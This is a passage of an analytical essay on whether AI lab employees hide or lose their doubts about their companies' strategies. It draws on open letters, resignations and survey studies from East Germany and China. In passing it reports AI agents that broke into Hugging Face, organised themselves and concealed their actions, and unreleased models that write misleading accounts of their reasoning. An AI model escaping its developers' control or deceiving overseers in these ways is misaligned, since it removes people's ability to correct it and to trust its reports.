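If the letters and resignations reflected new views, they should have come soon after an incident or a leap in what AI could do, and from several companies at once, including those with unsympathetic leaders. Safety and security staff would probably have signed first, because they see the evidence earliest. Whether people signed anonymously wouldn't depend much on their employer's position, and the signatories would describe being surprised.

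Many of those who spoke out pointed to recent developments. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating AI's abilities. Alex Cloud of Anthropic recalled that he wrote his own code a year earlier, but now gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs experiments for him. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the break-in at Hugging Face "a clear and undeniable warning sign".

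Meta is a useful case because the employees who signed were not following their chief executive. On the day the letter came out, Mark Zuckerberg told The New York Times that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Sixty-two Meta employees, including chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter, 51 of them by name. They were a very small part of Meta's workforce.

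The break-in can't explain the whole letter. OpenAI disclosed the break-in only seven days before the launch, which left little time to draft a statement, agree on its wording with rival companies and collect more than a thousand signatures, so the organisers had probably started earlier. The news could still have persuaded hesitant people to sign an existing text, and Nolan's report describes widespread alarm inside the labs.

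More evidence came in September. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, and the company said its AI agents now produced over three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked (Fortune, 2026). In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin argued that the Hugging Face incident differed in kind from earlier ones because OpenAI had lost control of agents that organised themselves and concealed what they were doing. He also cited an Anthropic report about users who had sought help with research relevant to bioweapons.

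But insiders had given similar warnings well before this. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while Leike's 2024 post got 6.1 million and Sharma's in February got about a million. Lichtenberg thought the arguments had changed less than the audience, which had since turned against data centres. Another explanation he suggested was an "availability cascade", Kuran and Sunstein's term for when a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it.

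People in an availability cascade acquire new beliefs, unlike those in Kuran's revolutions, who reveal beliefs they already held. The size of Coxon's audience therefore isn't evidence of what lab staff had been hiding or of whether he was right. A cascade could also happen inside a lab. An engineer who hears colleagues discuss extinction every day for a year may come to fear it without seeing new evidence or having hidden earlier doubts.

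### Did leaders make it safe to speak?

If staff were waiting for permission to speak, leaders should have spoken first, and signatures should have been most common at companies that approved. Staff there would have had little reason to hide their names, while staff elsewhere would have been more careful. Comments would also have stayed close to their company's position.

The order of events fits this explanation well. Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a pause almost eight weeks before the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. Both companies endorsed the letter. In September, two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

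The pattern across companies partly supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, and Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter but Google did not, and 35 percent of Google's signatories were anonymous, twice the share at OpenAI. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI began his comment by restating the company's position on the pace of AI and agreeing with it. Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had publicly supported being able to slow down.

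Permission from leaders explains other facts less well. Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI, so it would probably have had the highest signing rate even if Amodei had kept quiet. Its signatories were also more likely to be anonymous than OpenAI's, even though Amodei had signed and Altman was not among the leaders at the top of the list. At Meta, where permission was weakest, only 18 percent of the eleven signatories were anonymous. But eleven people are too few to show much, and the Meta employees with the most to fear may not have signed at all.

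Some comments went well beyond what a press office would suggest. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called what the industry was doing "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Endorsement by company leaders may have made it easier for them to sign, but it wasn't the source of those opinions.

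Staff who speak out could also influence their leaders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Coxon accused two companies by name and urged other researchers to use the moment "to call for different conditions". Anthropic had issued no corporate response when The Next Web published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. By the end of that week, Amodei had published his essay calling for a slower pace. He may have been writing it for some time, so the timing alone doesn't show that Coxon prompted him.

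The response to Amodei's essay resembled a cascade more closely than anything in the signature counts. Within 24 hours, leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, according to Martin. They can't have learned much about AI in a day, but they had learned that a rival was willing to go first. Chief executives, like their employees, can have thresholds for speaking out, and a leader who wants everyone to slow down has good reason not to be the only one to say so. Agreeing was also easy, because none of them had to slow down until the others did.

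For the July letter, leaders' approval and alarming events are better supported explanations than a sudden release of long-hidden dissent, though some hidden dissent may also have existed. The list of signatures doesn't show whether someone was already worried and signed because Amodei had, which revealed an old view, or thought the worry overblown and signed to fit in, which created a new gap between their public and private views.

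On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. People who follow his advice can speak more freely, but their leaving may make it harder for their colleagues to speak. In the ten-person team with thresholds from 0 to 9, suppose the one person willing to speak first resigns before anyone else. If the remaining nine count only critics who still work beside them, none of them ever speaks. If they also count critics outside the company, her resignation post could start them talking.

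The organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* could help separate these explanations by publishing anonymous daily signature counts for each company. A jump at every company on July 21 and 22 would suggest that the break-in had changed minds or overcome hesitation. A jump only at Anthropic, just after staff learned that Amodei had signed, would suggest that his signature had given them permission to sign. If signatures on individual teams grew slowly and then accelerated on days with no news, that would be the best evidence so far that colleagues had been waiting for one another to sign.

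## Does long falsification wear away the private view?

A researcher who hides her doubts about her lab's strategy for a month will still have them, but after five years of hiding them she may not. If many people change in this way, even a perfectly anonymous survey would find that staff's private views match their public ones. Outsiders would conclude that staff sincerely agree, and by then they would be right, even though the agreement began as pretence.

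A workforce's private doubts can fade in at least three ways. Employees may talk themselves into the company's position. They may keep their doubts but never explain them, so new colleagues don't hear the reasons. Or doubters may leave and believers take their places. Strictly speaking, only the first is erosion, because the person's private view moves towards the one she has been giving in public. But someone who polled the company in 2024 and again in 2026 couldn't tell which of the three had happened.

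### Do people come to believe what they say?

Psychologists have several explanations for why people might come to believe what they say in public. According to cognitive dissonance theory, saying what one doesn't think is uncomfortable, and changing one's mind relieves the discomfort. In self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes partly from what they do, so an engineer who has defended a release schedule 20 times may conclude that she must agree with it. According to theories of motivated self-deception, people persuade themselves because a sincere advocate is more convincing.

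In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published a test of cognitive dissonance theory that 39 laboratories had run with almost 5,000 participants. People who wrote an essay supporting a policy they disliked favoured it more afterwards than people who wrote about something neutral. But stressing that participants were free to refuse made no detectable difference, although the theory predicts that people who feel free will change their minds more.

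Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied self-persuasion at international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. They reported in 2022 that debaters' factual beliefs and confidence had shifted towards the side they had to argue. An hour of exchanging arguments with the other side did not undo the shift.

A lab employee who gives recruiting talks is in a similar position to those debaters, except that she chose her side when she took the job. Both experiments covered only hours, so they don't show whether small shifts accumulate over a career or wear off by the next morning.

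Staff at several labs believe that their own company would use powerful AI more responsibly than its rivals. They can't all be right, and the belief is comforting for people who are helping to speed up the race. But it may not have come from repeating the company line, since many of them probably chose the employer they already trusted most.

### What happens to arguments that nobody makes?

Kuran was more interested in how falsification affects a whole group's knowledge. *The Unthinkable and the Unthought* (Kuran, 1993) argues that public discussion shapes what individuals perceive and understand, so people who misrepresent their beliefs in public also distort what others privately know. Beliefs that people treat as unthinkable tend to disappear from a society's stock of ideas and become "unthought".

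Long falsification could reduce the number of private doubters at a lab without any of them changing their mind. In a hypothetical lab of 100 employees, 40 doubt the strategy but never explain why. Each year 25 people leave, regardless of their views, and 25 undecided recruits replace them. If the recruits heard the doubters' arguments, 40 percent would come to agree, but because they don't, only 10 percent do. The lab has about 33 doubters after one year, 27 after two and 17 after five.

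The recruits in this example sincerely believe what they have heard, so they aren't falsifying their views, and an anonymous survey would accurately record their support for the strategy. But their support would be poor evidence that the strategy is sound, because they have heard only one side.

Recruits to a frontier lab can read the company's critics, and many have done so before they apply. General arguments about the dangers of a race are therefore unlikely to become unthought. Arguments that depend on inside information are more easily lost. If the engineers who know why a monitoring system fails keep the reasons to themselves, new colleagues can't find them on the internet. Reassuring arguments may also go missing. At a lab whose leaders often warn of catastrophe, an engineer who has good reasons to think the danger is overblown may not share them, and newcomers then hear only the warnings.

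### How do departures and hiring change a workforce's opinion?

Suppose again that 40 of a lab's 100 employees doubt its strategy. In one year, 20 doubters and 5 believers leave, and 5 doubters and 20 believers join. The share of doubters falls from 40 percent to 25 percent, though no one changed their mind.

Departures account for more of the fall than hiring does. If 40 percent of the 25 recruits had been doubters, the same share as among the original staff, the lab would have ended the year with 30 doubters. If people had instead left regardless of their views and hiring had stayed the same, it would have ended with 35.

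A fast-growing company can get the same result with no departures. If the original 100 employees all stay and the lab hires another 100, of whom 10 are doubters, then 50 of its 200 employees doubt the strategy, which is again 25 percent. Leo Gao said that OpenAI had grown fast and that many worried people refuse to join, so this may be closer to what happened there. Reporters cover resignations but rarely hear about declined job offers, so outsiders probably underestimate the effect of hiring.

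Selective exit can also make the remaining doubters quieter as a group. Suppose 15 of the 40 doubters speak their minds and 25 keep silent. If 12 of the candid ones and 8 of the silent ones leave, only 3 of the remaining 20 are candid. A new recruit might then hear from four-fifths fewer doubters, although the total number has only halved. Departures can therefore cause the loss of arguments that Kuran described, even if nobody who stays becomes more timid.

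Doubters who leave one lab often join another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike moved there from OpenAI in 2024. Such moves make the first lab's workforce less worried and the second's more worried, without changing the level of worry across the industry. They may partly explain why Anthropic's staff were more likely than OpenAI's to sign *Pacing the Frontier*. At a company that attracts worried people, selection could instead reduce the number of staff who privately think its warnings are exaggerated.

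Money can slow selective exit or even reverse it. A doubter with unvested shares may stay until they vest, while a contented colleague leaves to start a company. No lab seems to have published figures on whether doubters leave at a higher rate than believers, so the example illustrates how the process works but can't be used to estimate its size.

### Did living under communism change what East Germans wanted?

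The best evidence on how decades in one political system affect people's opinions comes from Germany. The Allies divided the country after 1945 for reasons unrelated to its inhabitants' views on government, and it reunified in 1990. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used West Germans as a comparison group for East Germans who had lived under communism.

The data came from a large survey that returned to the same households every year. The 1997 and 2002 rounds included questions about who should be responsible for people's financial security in five situations: unemployment, illness, old age, raising a family and needing care. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to answer "only the state" or "mostly the state", after adjusting for income, education, occupation and other differences.

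The gap was wider among people who had spent longer under communism. Depending on the question, it was 3 to 11 points for Germans born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier. About a quarter of the overall gap disappeared when the researchers accounted for government transfers to the poorer eastern states, which gave people there a financial reason to favour state support.

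By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. To find out whether East Germans had changed their minds or older people had died and been replaced in the survey by younger ones, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln repeated the analysis using only people who had answered both times. Among them the gap narrowed, on average, about two-thirds as much as in the full sample, so they attributed two-thirds of the change to people changing their minds and one-third to generational turnover. Someone with two rounds of confidential answers from a lab could separate changes of mind from changes of staff in the same way.

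Selective emigration could also explain the original gap. About 3 million people left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, from a population that had peaked at 19.1 million. If people who disliked state control were the most likely to leave, those who stayed would have favoured it more from the start. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln replied that if selection were the whole explanation, and each person's preferences were fixed, individual East Germans would not have moved towards the western view after reunification. That is a good argument against selection as the only cause, but emigration could still have produced part of the gap.

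The same uncertainty applies to the East Germans who later moved west. In the survey, they differed from West Germans less than half as much as the East Germans who had stayed did. Living among West Germans may have changed their minds, or they may have been less attached to the state before they moved. Comparing former lab employees with current ones raises the same problem.

Later rounds of the survey cast doubt on steady convergence. In 2017, 27 years after reunification, East Germans were still more likely than West Germans to favour a strong role for the state. The gap had narrowed since 2002 mostly because younger people had replaced older ones. The 2,327 people who answered in all three years showed no significant further convergence. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with a parent from the East leaned more towards the state on all five questions, though the difference was statistically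 significant on only two. They had never lived under communism, so their parents had probably passed the attitude on.

The answers were probably sincere, since nobody in 1997 had to praise a government that no longer existed. But they don't show who had been falsifying before 1989. East Germans had also grown up with communist schools and television, and had become used to a state that provided for them. The survey first measured these views seven years after reunification, when mass unemployment in the East could have given people new reasons to want state help. The German evidence therefore shows that an environment can have a lasting influence on opinion, but it doesn't separate the effect of saying things one doesn't believe from the environment's other effects.

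A later set of questions comes closer to separating them. In 2018 the survey asked East Germans about their lives under the old regime. Those who said they had joined the protests of 1989 and 1990, and had not belonged to the ruling party or worked in sensitive state jobs, had presumably disagreed with the government. Yet in 1997 they too had been significantly more favourable to state provision than West Germans on four of the five questions. They reported their opposition to the government almost 30 years later, and some may have exaggerated it. If most remembered correctly, a person can reject a government and still absorb many of its assumptions.

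A lab employee could do the same. She might distrust her chief executive for years while gradually accepting that somebody will build superintelligence whatever happens. A survey that measured only her trust in the leadership would miss this change, which matters more than that trust for her opinion of the race.

### Do people under pressure in China lie or believe?

Two studies from China measured public and private opinion more directly. *Lying or Believing?* (Jiang and Yang, 2013) used a national survey that happened to be under way on September 25, 2006, when Chinese television announced that Chen Liangyu, Shanghai's popular Communist Party chief, had been dismissed for corruption. Many people suspected that he had really lost a power struggle. Interviewers had spoken to 119 people in Shanghai before the news and spoke to another 281 there afterwards.

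The researchers compared answers to two sets of three questions. The first set was politically sensitive, and included whether "following the government can never be wrong". The second was less obviously about loyalty, and covered how happy people were, whether courts always side with the government in major cases, and which group had gained most in the previous ten years. The researchers estimated how each set of answers changed after the dismissal, using other provinces as a comparison.

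Expressed support for the government rose by roughly a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. Support measured by the indirect questions fell by about 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations. People also expressed more loyalty when speaking to older interviewers, whom they were more likely to mistake for officials. Jiang and Yang concluded that many residents had become more critical in private and more careful in public.

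Happiness is an odd measure of support for a government, since someone can be sad to lose a local leader and still trust the people who removed him. The researchers tested a version of this objection, that Shanghai's residents were sad to lose Chen but impressed by the national leadership's strength. If so, residents should have wanted the state to run more industries or become more optimistic about their own finances, and they did neither. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but it rests on indirect evidence about what people privately thought.

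The survey ended within seven weeks of the dismissal, so it can't show how years of pretending would have affected people's private views. But it is evidence against the idea that pressure quickly changes private views to match public ones, because in Shanghai the gap between them widened.

The gap was among the widest for public employees, whose careers depended on the state. Private employees also grew more critical, but they didn't express more support. The gap was also especially wide among people aged 50 to 60, who had grown up during the Cultural Revolution, when a careless remark could ruin a family. If years of enforced loyalty reliably produced real loyalty, this generation should have had less to hide. They may instead have learned early to keep their opinions separate from what they said. But they were reacting to a new event, so their answers don't show that any particular doubt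 had survived since the 1960s.

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, found something quite different among university students in Beijing. Their 18-month experiment began with about 1,800 students. They gave some of the students a free tool for getting around China's internet censorship and encouraged a randomly chosen part of that group to read foreign news for four months, partly by paying $2.50 for each correct answer to a news quiz.

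Free access alone had almost no effect on what students read. Nearly half never activated the tool, and those who spent time on foreign sites mostly ignored the news. Students who also received the encouragement kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. By the end, their trust in China's central government was 1.58 points lower on a 0-to-10 scale than that of students who had not been exposed to foreign news.

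The students did not seem to have been hiding this distrust at the outset. Chen and Yang checked with a list experiment, which estimated that 69.7 percent did not completely trust the central government. When asked directly, 68.9 percent said so, a difference that chance could easily explain. So the students who changed their minds had probably believed what they said at first. They had not come across the information that would make them doubt it and had not expected it to be worth looking for.

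This is close to the loss of arguments that Kuran described, but with a state censor in place of silent colleagues. It also suggests that the loss can be reversed, since a modest amount of reading changed people's opinions. The information spread only weakly between people. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. At a lab, a single candid employee might likewise inform a few friends but not most of the company.

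Reading what the censors had hidden made the students more sceptical but no more likely to take part in protests. It did make them more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, by 13.5 percentage points over the roughly 21 percent of other students who planned to go. If many of them followed their plans, the country would lose some of its new sceptics.

These were elite students, and about a quarter of them dropped out of the study. The list experiment also tested only one statement, in a private survey run by independent academics, whereas Shanghai's residents were talking to an interviewer face to face during a political crisis. Other list experiments in China have found a good deal of concealed opposition to the Communist Party, with no sign that it is concentrated among the wealthy, educated and urban. Chinese citizens evidently falsify more on some questions and at some times than others,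 so it isn't safe to assume either that people who agree with those in power are lying or that they believe what they say.

### Can private doubts last for decades?

The strongest argument that long falsification doesn't wear away private views is that communist governments demanded public loyalty for 40 years and many of their citizens apparently never gave it in private. In East Germany's first free election, in March 1990, an alliance of conservative parties that promised rapid reunification won 48 percent of the vote, and the successor to the ruling party won 16 percent. Because the ballots were secret, the result shows that most voters did not want the party they had publicly supported for decades, though they may have absorbed some of its ideas.

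The election doesn't show how long the voters had felt that way. Some had surely doubted the regime since the 1950s. Others may have believed in it until the economy stagnated, or turned against it only after the Wall had fallen and the West was offering its currency. To show that doubts had survived for decades, researchers would need repeated, confidential records of the same people's opinions over that period, which are hard to collect in a police state.

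Knowing that one is under pressure may help protect a private view. Someone who marches past party officials to keep her job can explain her behaviour without concluding that she loves the party. Self-perception theory and dissonance theory both predict that she will change her mind less than someone who feels free to refuse. However, the large replication by Vaidis and colleagues found no such effect of perceived freedom, at least in a short experiment.

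If awareness does protect people, it may protect lab employees less than it protected East Germans. An engineer at a frontier lab applied for her job, is very well paid and could resign tomorrow. The pressures on her can also be as vague as the "miasma of fear" that one former OpenAI and DeepMind employee described. An employee who feels uneasy about criticising the company's strategy but can't say what would happen if she did might easily decide that she doesn't much object to it.

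In other respects her doubts are more likely to survive. She has usually spent a few years at the company rather than a lifetime under its rule, and she can read its critics and talk to friends who work elsewhere. She can also quit, whereas most East Germans could not leave once the Wall was up. If her work conflicts with her opinion, she may leave before her opinion changes. This suggests that selective exit would be a more common cause of fading doubts at labs than erosion, though nobody has the data to confirm it.

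### What do former lab employees say about their own views?

Public accounts by people who have left labs mostly describe growing worry. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 after a decade there, told The New York Times that he had once expected AI to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or even later, and no longer thought so. Before he joined OpenAI in 2022, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that artificial general intelligence might arrive in 2050. Soon after leaving in 2024, he told the same newspaper that it had a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2027, and he said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly.

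Both men said their concerns grew while they were employed, which is the opposite of erosion. They attributed the change largely to how fast the technology was improving. Hinton also wrote that he had left so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how this would affect Google. Given that constraint, outsiders can't tell how long he held his new view before he felt free to express it fully.

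These accounts are weak evidence against erosion because people whose doubts faded have little reason to write about it. Suppose 100 people join labs with serious doubts, and over five years 70 lose their doubts and 30 keep them. Of those 30, 15 resign, and 5 of the 15 publish their reasons. The other 70 publish nothing. A reader of the five accounts would conclude that doubts survive years of employment, although 70 of the 100 people lost theirs.

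Another problem is that people can misremember their past opinions. The political scientist Gregory Markus compared the views Americans gave on political issues in 1973 with how the same people recalled those views in 1982. Their recollections were closer to their 1982 opinions than to their 1973 answers. So a former employee who is now very worried may sincerely remember having been worried all along, and one who came to trust the company may forget how sceptical she was when she joined.

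People who leave a lab also enter a new social circle. If a former employee joins a group that campaigns against the AI race, her colleagues there will welcome an account of long-suppressed doubts. If she starts a company that relies on her old employer's models, she has a reason to be polite about the lab. She still faces pressure, though of a different kind, so what she says after leaving isn't necessarily her private view.

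Drake Thomas of Anthropic described watching for changes in himself when he listed his biases, which few people still at a lab have done. This may help, but it can't show him how he would think if he worked somewhere else.

### A study that could tell the explanations apart

Researchers would have to follow the same people for several years. They could recruit participants when labs offer them jobs, and include people who decline the offer. They would ask the same confidential questions every six months, and continue for at least two years after a participant left the lab.

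The questions should be specific enough to mean the same thing each time. Participants could say whether all labs should slow down together, whether their own should slow down alone, and how likely they think a particular kind of disaster is by a given date. They would also report what they had recently told colleagues and outsiders on the same subjects, which would identify those who were falsifying. They would then write the best argument they know against their employer's strategy. If recruits who had spent two years at a lab gave weaker arguments than they had on arrival, that would suggest the case against the strategy was disappearing from conversation.

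Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Why doubts fade | Employees who stay | New recruits | People who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-persuasion | Doubters move towards the company's view, especially if they often defend it | Arrive with doubts and gradually lose them | May move back after leaving |
| Missing arguments | Established doubters change little | Undecided recruits adopt the company's view and can't state the case against it | May change their minds when they meet the arguments elsewhere |
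| Selective exit and hiring | Little change | Include fewer doubters from the first day | Include more doubters, whose views are the same before and after leaving |

More than one pattern could appear at the same company, and the researchers could measure how much each contributed. In the earlier example of selective exit, 75 of the original 100 employees stay, and 20 of those 75 are doubters. If the 75 still include 20 doubters a year later, turnover explains the whole fall. If they include only 12, some have also changed their minds.

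Following the same people also gives much more precise results than polling a new sample each time. Suppose 500 employees answer twice, and the share of doubters falls from 40 to 35 percent because 8 percent of all the employees stop doubting and 3 percent start. The margin of error on the 5-point fall is about 3 points. With two separate samples of 500, it would be about 6 points, so the researchers couldn't be confident that anything had changed.

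Some employees will change their minds for good reasons. Safety methods may improve, or a feared disaster may not happen. Comparing staff with people who declined job offers and with university researchers would help to reveal this. If the share of doubters fell by 12 points among lab staff and by 8 points among similar outsiders, events in the wider world could account for about two-thirds of the fall among staff. Some of the remaining 4 points would still come from staff who had learned something reassuring that outsiders couldn't know, so the researchers should ask people who changed their minds what persuaded them.

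Two small experiments could help identify causes. A lab could ask for volunteers to give recruiting talks and choose among them at random. If the volunteers who gave talks moved further towards the company's view than those who didn't, defending the strategy had probably changed their minds. Researchers could also give a random half of new recruits a well-argued case against the strategy by a former insider, much as Chen and Yang encouraged some students to read foreign news. A large and lasting effect on the recruits' views would suggest that they had not been hearing such arguments at work.

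Participants would have reason to worry about their privacy, because researchers must link each person's answers over the years. An organisation outside the labs could hold the key that connects names to answers, and publish only results that combine several companies. The researchers would also have to keep people in the study after they change jobs. If doubters stopped answering sooner than believers, doubt would appear to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing the last answers of those who dropped out with the answers of those who continued would show how serious this bias was.

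## How should an outsider read what insiders say?

When a lab employee praises her company's strategy, an outsider has to judge whether she believes what she says and whether her belief is a reason for anyone else to agree. Preference falsification affects only the first judgement, while erosion and selective exit affect the second because they can make even a sincere opinion nearly useless as evidence about the strategy.

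### Does she believe it?

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update the probability of a claim on new evidence. It compares how often the evidence would appear if the claim were true with how often it would appear if the claim were false.

In an example with invented numbers, an outsider starts with even odds that an employee doubts her lab's strategy. Asked in public, 95 percent of believers would endorse it. So would 70 percent of doubters, because of the pressure on them. If she endorses it, the chance that she believes in it is

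0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58 percent

That is only 8 points higher than before she spoke. If she declines to endorse it, the chance that she doubts it is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 86 percent

The outsider learns much more from a refusal because believers rarely refuse. But an engineer's silence counts as a refusal only if she had the chance to endorse the strategy and turned it down. And if 20 percent of believers also declined, perhaps because they never discuss work in public, a refusal would raise the chance that she doubts the strategy to only 60 percent.

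The value of an endorsement depends mostly on how freely doubters can speak. At a lab where only 20 percent of doubters would endorse the strategy, the same praise would raise the chance that the speaker is sincere to 83 percent. So a company that wants outsiders to believe its staff's praise has a selfish reason to protect the staff's right to criticise it.

### What does her belief show about the strategy?

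Suppose the strategy is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A researcher who judges for herself would believe in it 70 percent of the time if it is sound and 40 percent of the time if it is unsound. If the outsider knew that she believed in it, he should put the chance that it is sound at 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.40), or 64 percent.

He learns almost nothing from her public endorsement alone. Under the pressure in the first example, she would endorse a sound strategy 87.5 percent of the time (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.70) and an unsound one 80 percent of the time (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.70). Her endorsement raises the chance that the strategy is sound from 50 to 52 percent.

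A trusted anonymous survey would remove the pressure and restore the 64 percent, unless erosion had already happened. Suppose that over several years, 80 percent of doubters adopt the company's view whether or not it is right. Then 94 percent of staff would believe in the strategy if it were sound, and 88 percent would if it were unsound. A sincere, anonymous endorsement would again raise the chance that the strategy is sound to only 52 percent. No survey method could fix this, because staff would already be reporting what they believe.

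If erosion affects all doubters equally, the doubts that survive it are as informative as doubts were before. Before erosion, 30 percent of staff would have doubted a sound strategy and 60 percent an unsound one. Afterwards the figures are 6 and 12 percent. Staff are still twice as likely to doubt an unsound strategy, so a sincere doubt still raises the chance that the strategy is unsound to 67 percent. The surviving doubts are less informative if only the stubborn keep doubting, and more informative if only those with the best evidence do.

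Selective exit weakens the evidence less in this example. If 80 percent of doubters leave instead of changing their minds, a sincere endorsement from someone who stayed raises the chance that the strategy is sound to 54 percent.

Testimony is also weaker when insiders rely on the same source. If ten researchers each examined the strategy independently and came to believe in it, the odds that it is sound would rise to about 270 to 1. If all ten had trusted the same internal memo, the odds would be 1.75 to 1, the same as for one researcher. Beliefs within a lab about its rivals may often depend on shared sources like this, since few employees can check them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at the company about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

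Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards that more powerful models need, may have led sincere insiders to mislead outsiders. In February 2026 the company dropped what many people had taken as a promise to pause unilaterally if it couldn't meet its own safety standards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, explained it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He said they had also told him that the company was on track to keep out state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it failed. He had only an amateur's background in computer security, but he thought that level of protection was unachievable. Karnofsky now wrote that he saw no plausible way to reach it in time without pausing or doing something about as drastic.

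This is one critic's memory of his own arguments, and he may best remember the ones he turned out to be right about. But if his account is accurate, the employees were probably sincere and mistaken, so anonymity would not have helped. The text of the policy was a better guide than the employees, because it had always allowed the company to make revisions.

### How does length of service change the value of testimony?

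New recruits formed their opinions elsewhere, and those opinions have had little time to erode. But they chose to join, and they know little about the company that outsiders don't. Their testimony is most useful as a baseline. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, set out his view of AI companies about two weeks before he started at one. He showed the essay to the communications staff of both his old and new employers, so he wasn't writing entirely free of pressure, though he said he spoke only for himself. If he writes on the subject again in 2028, readers can see what changed and ask him why.

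Long-serving staff know the most, but they have also had the longest to absorb the company's assumptions. An outsider should give more weight to the facts they report than to their overall verdict, and more to their doubts than to their agreement. When they change their minds, the evidence they cite matters more than the direction of the change.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, described such a change in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Early in 2025, deception in newly trained models worried him enough that he wrote an internal memo about it. When he wrote the essay, he was more optimistic than ever. He based this mainly on automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Models released later in 2025 did much better in these audits than models from that spring.

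His opinion moved in a direction that suited his employer, as it would have if his judgment had eroded. But he gave measurements that others can dispute, called the audits very imperfect, and said aligning superintelligence remained unsolved. Those details are a better reason to take him seriously than his optimism is.

Leike wrote that the memo expressing worry "didn't age well". If staff tell the public about their fears only after deciding those fears were unfounded, outsiders will see only fears that turned out to be unfounded, and none that staff still hold.

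Former employees can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Someone who left in 2024 may understand how executives make decisions but know nothing about the models of late 2026. Former employees may also have been unusually doubtful from the start. A fact deserves more confidence when a recent recruit, a ten-year veteran and a former employee report it independently than when three people from one of those groups do, because the groups have different biases.

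### What does each kind of witness offer?

| Witness | Pressure removed | Bias added | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff, named | Very little, unless their managers agree with them | Loyalty, shares, the wish to keep their influence | Earlier statements, published test results |
| Current staff, anonymous | Fear of the employer, if they trust the reporter | Grievance without accountability | Documents, other sources, the logic of their arguments |
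| Former staff | A manager's approval and the threat of dismissal, though shares and contracts may still matter | Grievance, a new employer, book sales, the need to justify leaving | Dates of employment, what they could have seen, what they said before they left |
| Executives | Most of the fear of bosses, but not of boards or investors | Fundraising, lobbying, self-justification | Spending, delayed releases, the company's position on particular bills |

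Named staff are easiest to check when they publish something they first wrote for colleagues. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) is a public version of a document he wrote for Anthropic staff about a month earlier. Outsiders can't compare the two versions, but his colleagues can, so he would risk embarrassment if he had changed his message for the public.

It helps to separate anonymous staff's arguments from their observations. A researcher told Mills that if companies make models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Readers can assess that reasoning without knowing who offered it. But to assess her sources' claim that some unreleased models already write misleading accounts of their own reasoning, readers need to know how many people saw this, in which tests, and whether anyone has kept the records.

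Joe Benton's testimony shows the strengths and complications of testimony from a former employee. He backed Coxon's account in September 2026, about two weeks after leaving Anthropic's safety team. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the systems they were building. He vouched for Hubinger, his former manager, on the grounds that Hubinger had worked on these dangers for almost a decade, starting long before language models made anyone rich.

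That is good evidence that Hubinger didn't invent his fear to sell shares. It is weaker evidence that the fear is correct, since someone who has spent ten years on a danger also has a professional stake in its importance. Benton has a stake too, because he called for companies to submit to independent assessments when he was about to join METR, the nonprofit that assesses AI risks. He may well have chosen METR because he already believed in such assessments, so his new job doesn't justify dismissing him. Still, it is a reason to give more weight to the parts of his essay that others can verify, such as the incidents it cites, than to his impressions of how colleagues felt.

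Outsiders can learn more from what executives do than from how alarmed they sound. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A pause delays a company's work, so it is better evidence of concern than an executive's essay, though OpenAI also needed to repair its security and reputation.

Independent reviewers could check much of this, but they are hard to find. Karnofsky wanted Anthropic's outside reviewers to have no shares in the company and no connections that could look like a conflict of interest. He noted that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as the nonprofits that might do the reviews, and could become major donors to them.

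### When does a statement against interest count?

American courts can sometimes accept second-hand evidence of a remark so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Outsiders can reason the same way when an insider says something that could make her lose money, status or friends.

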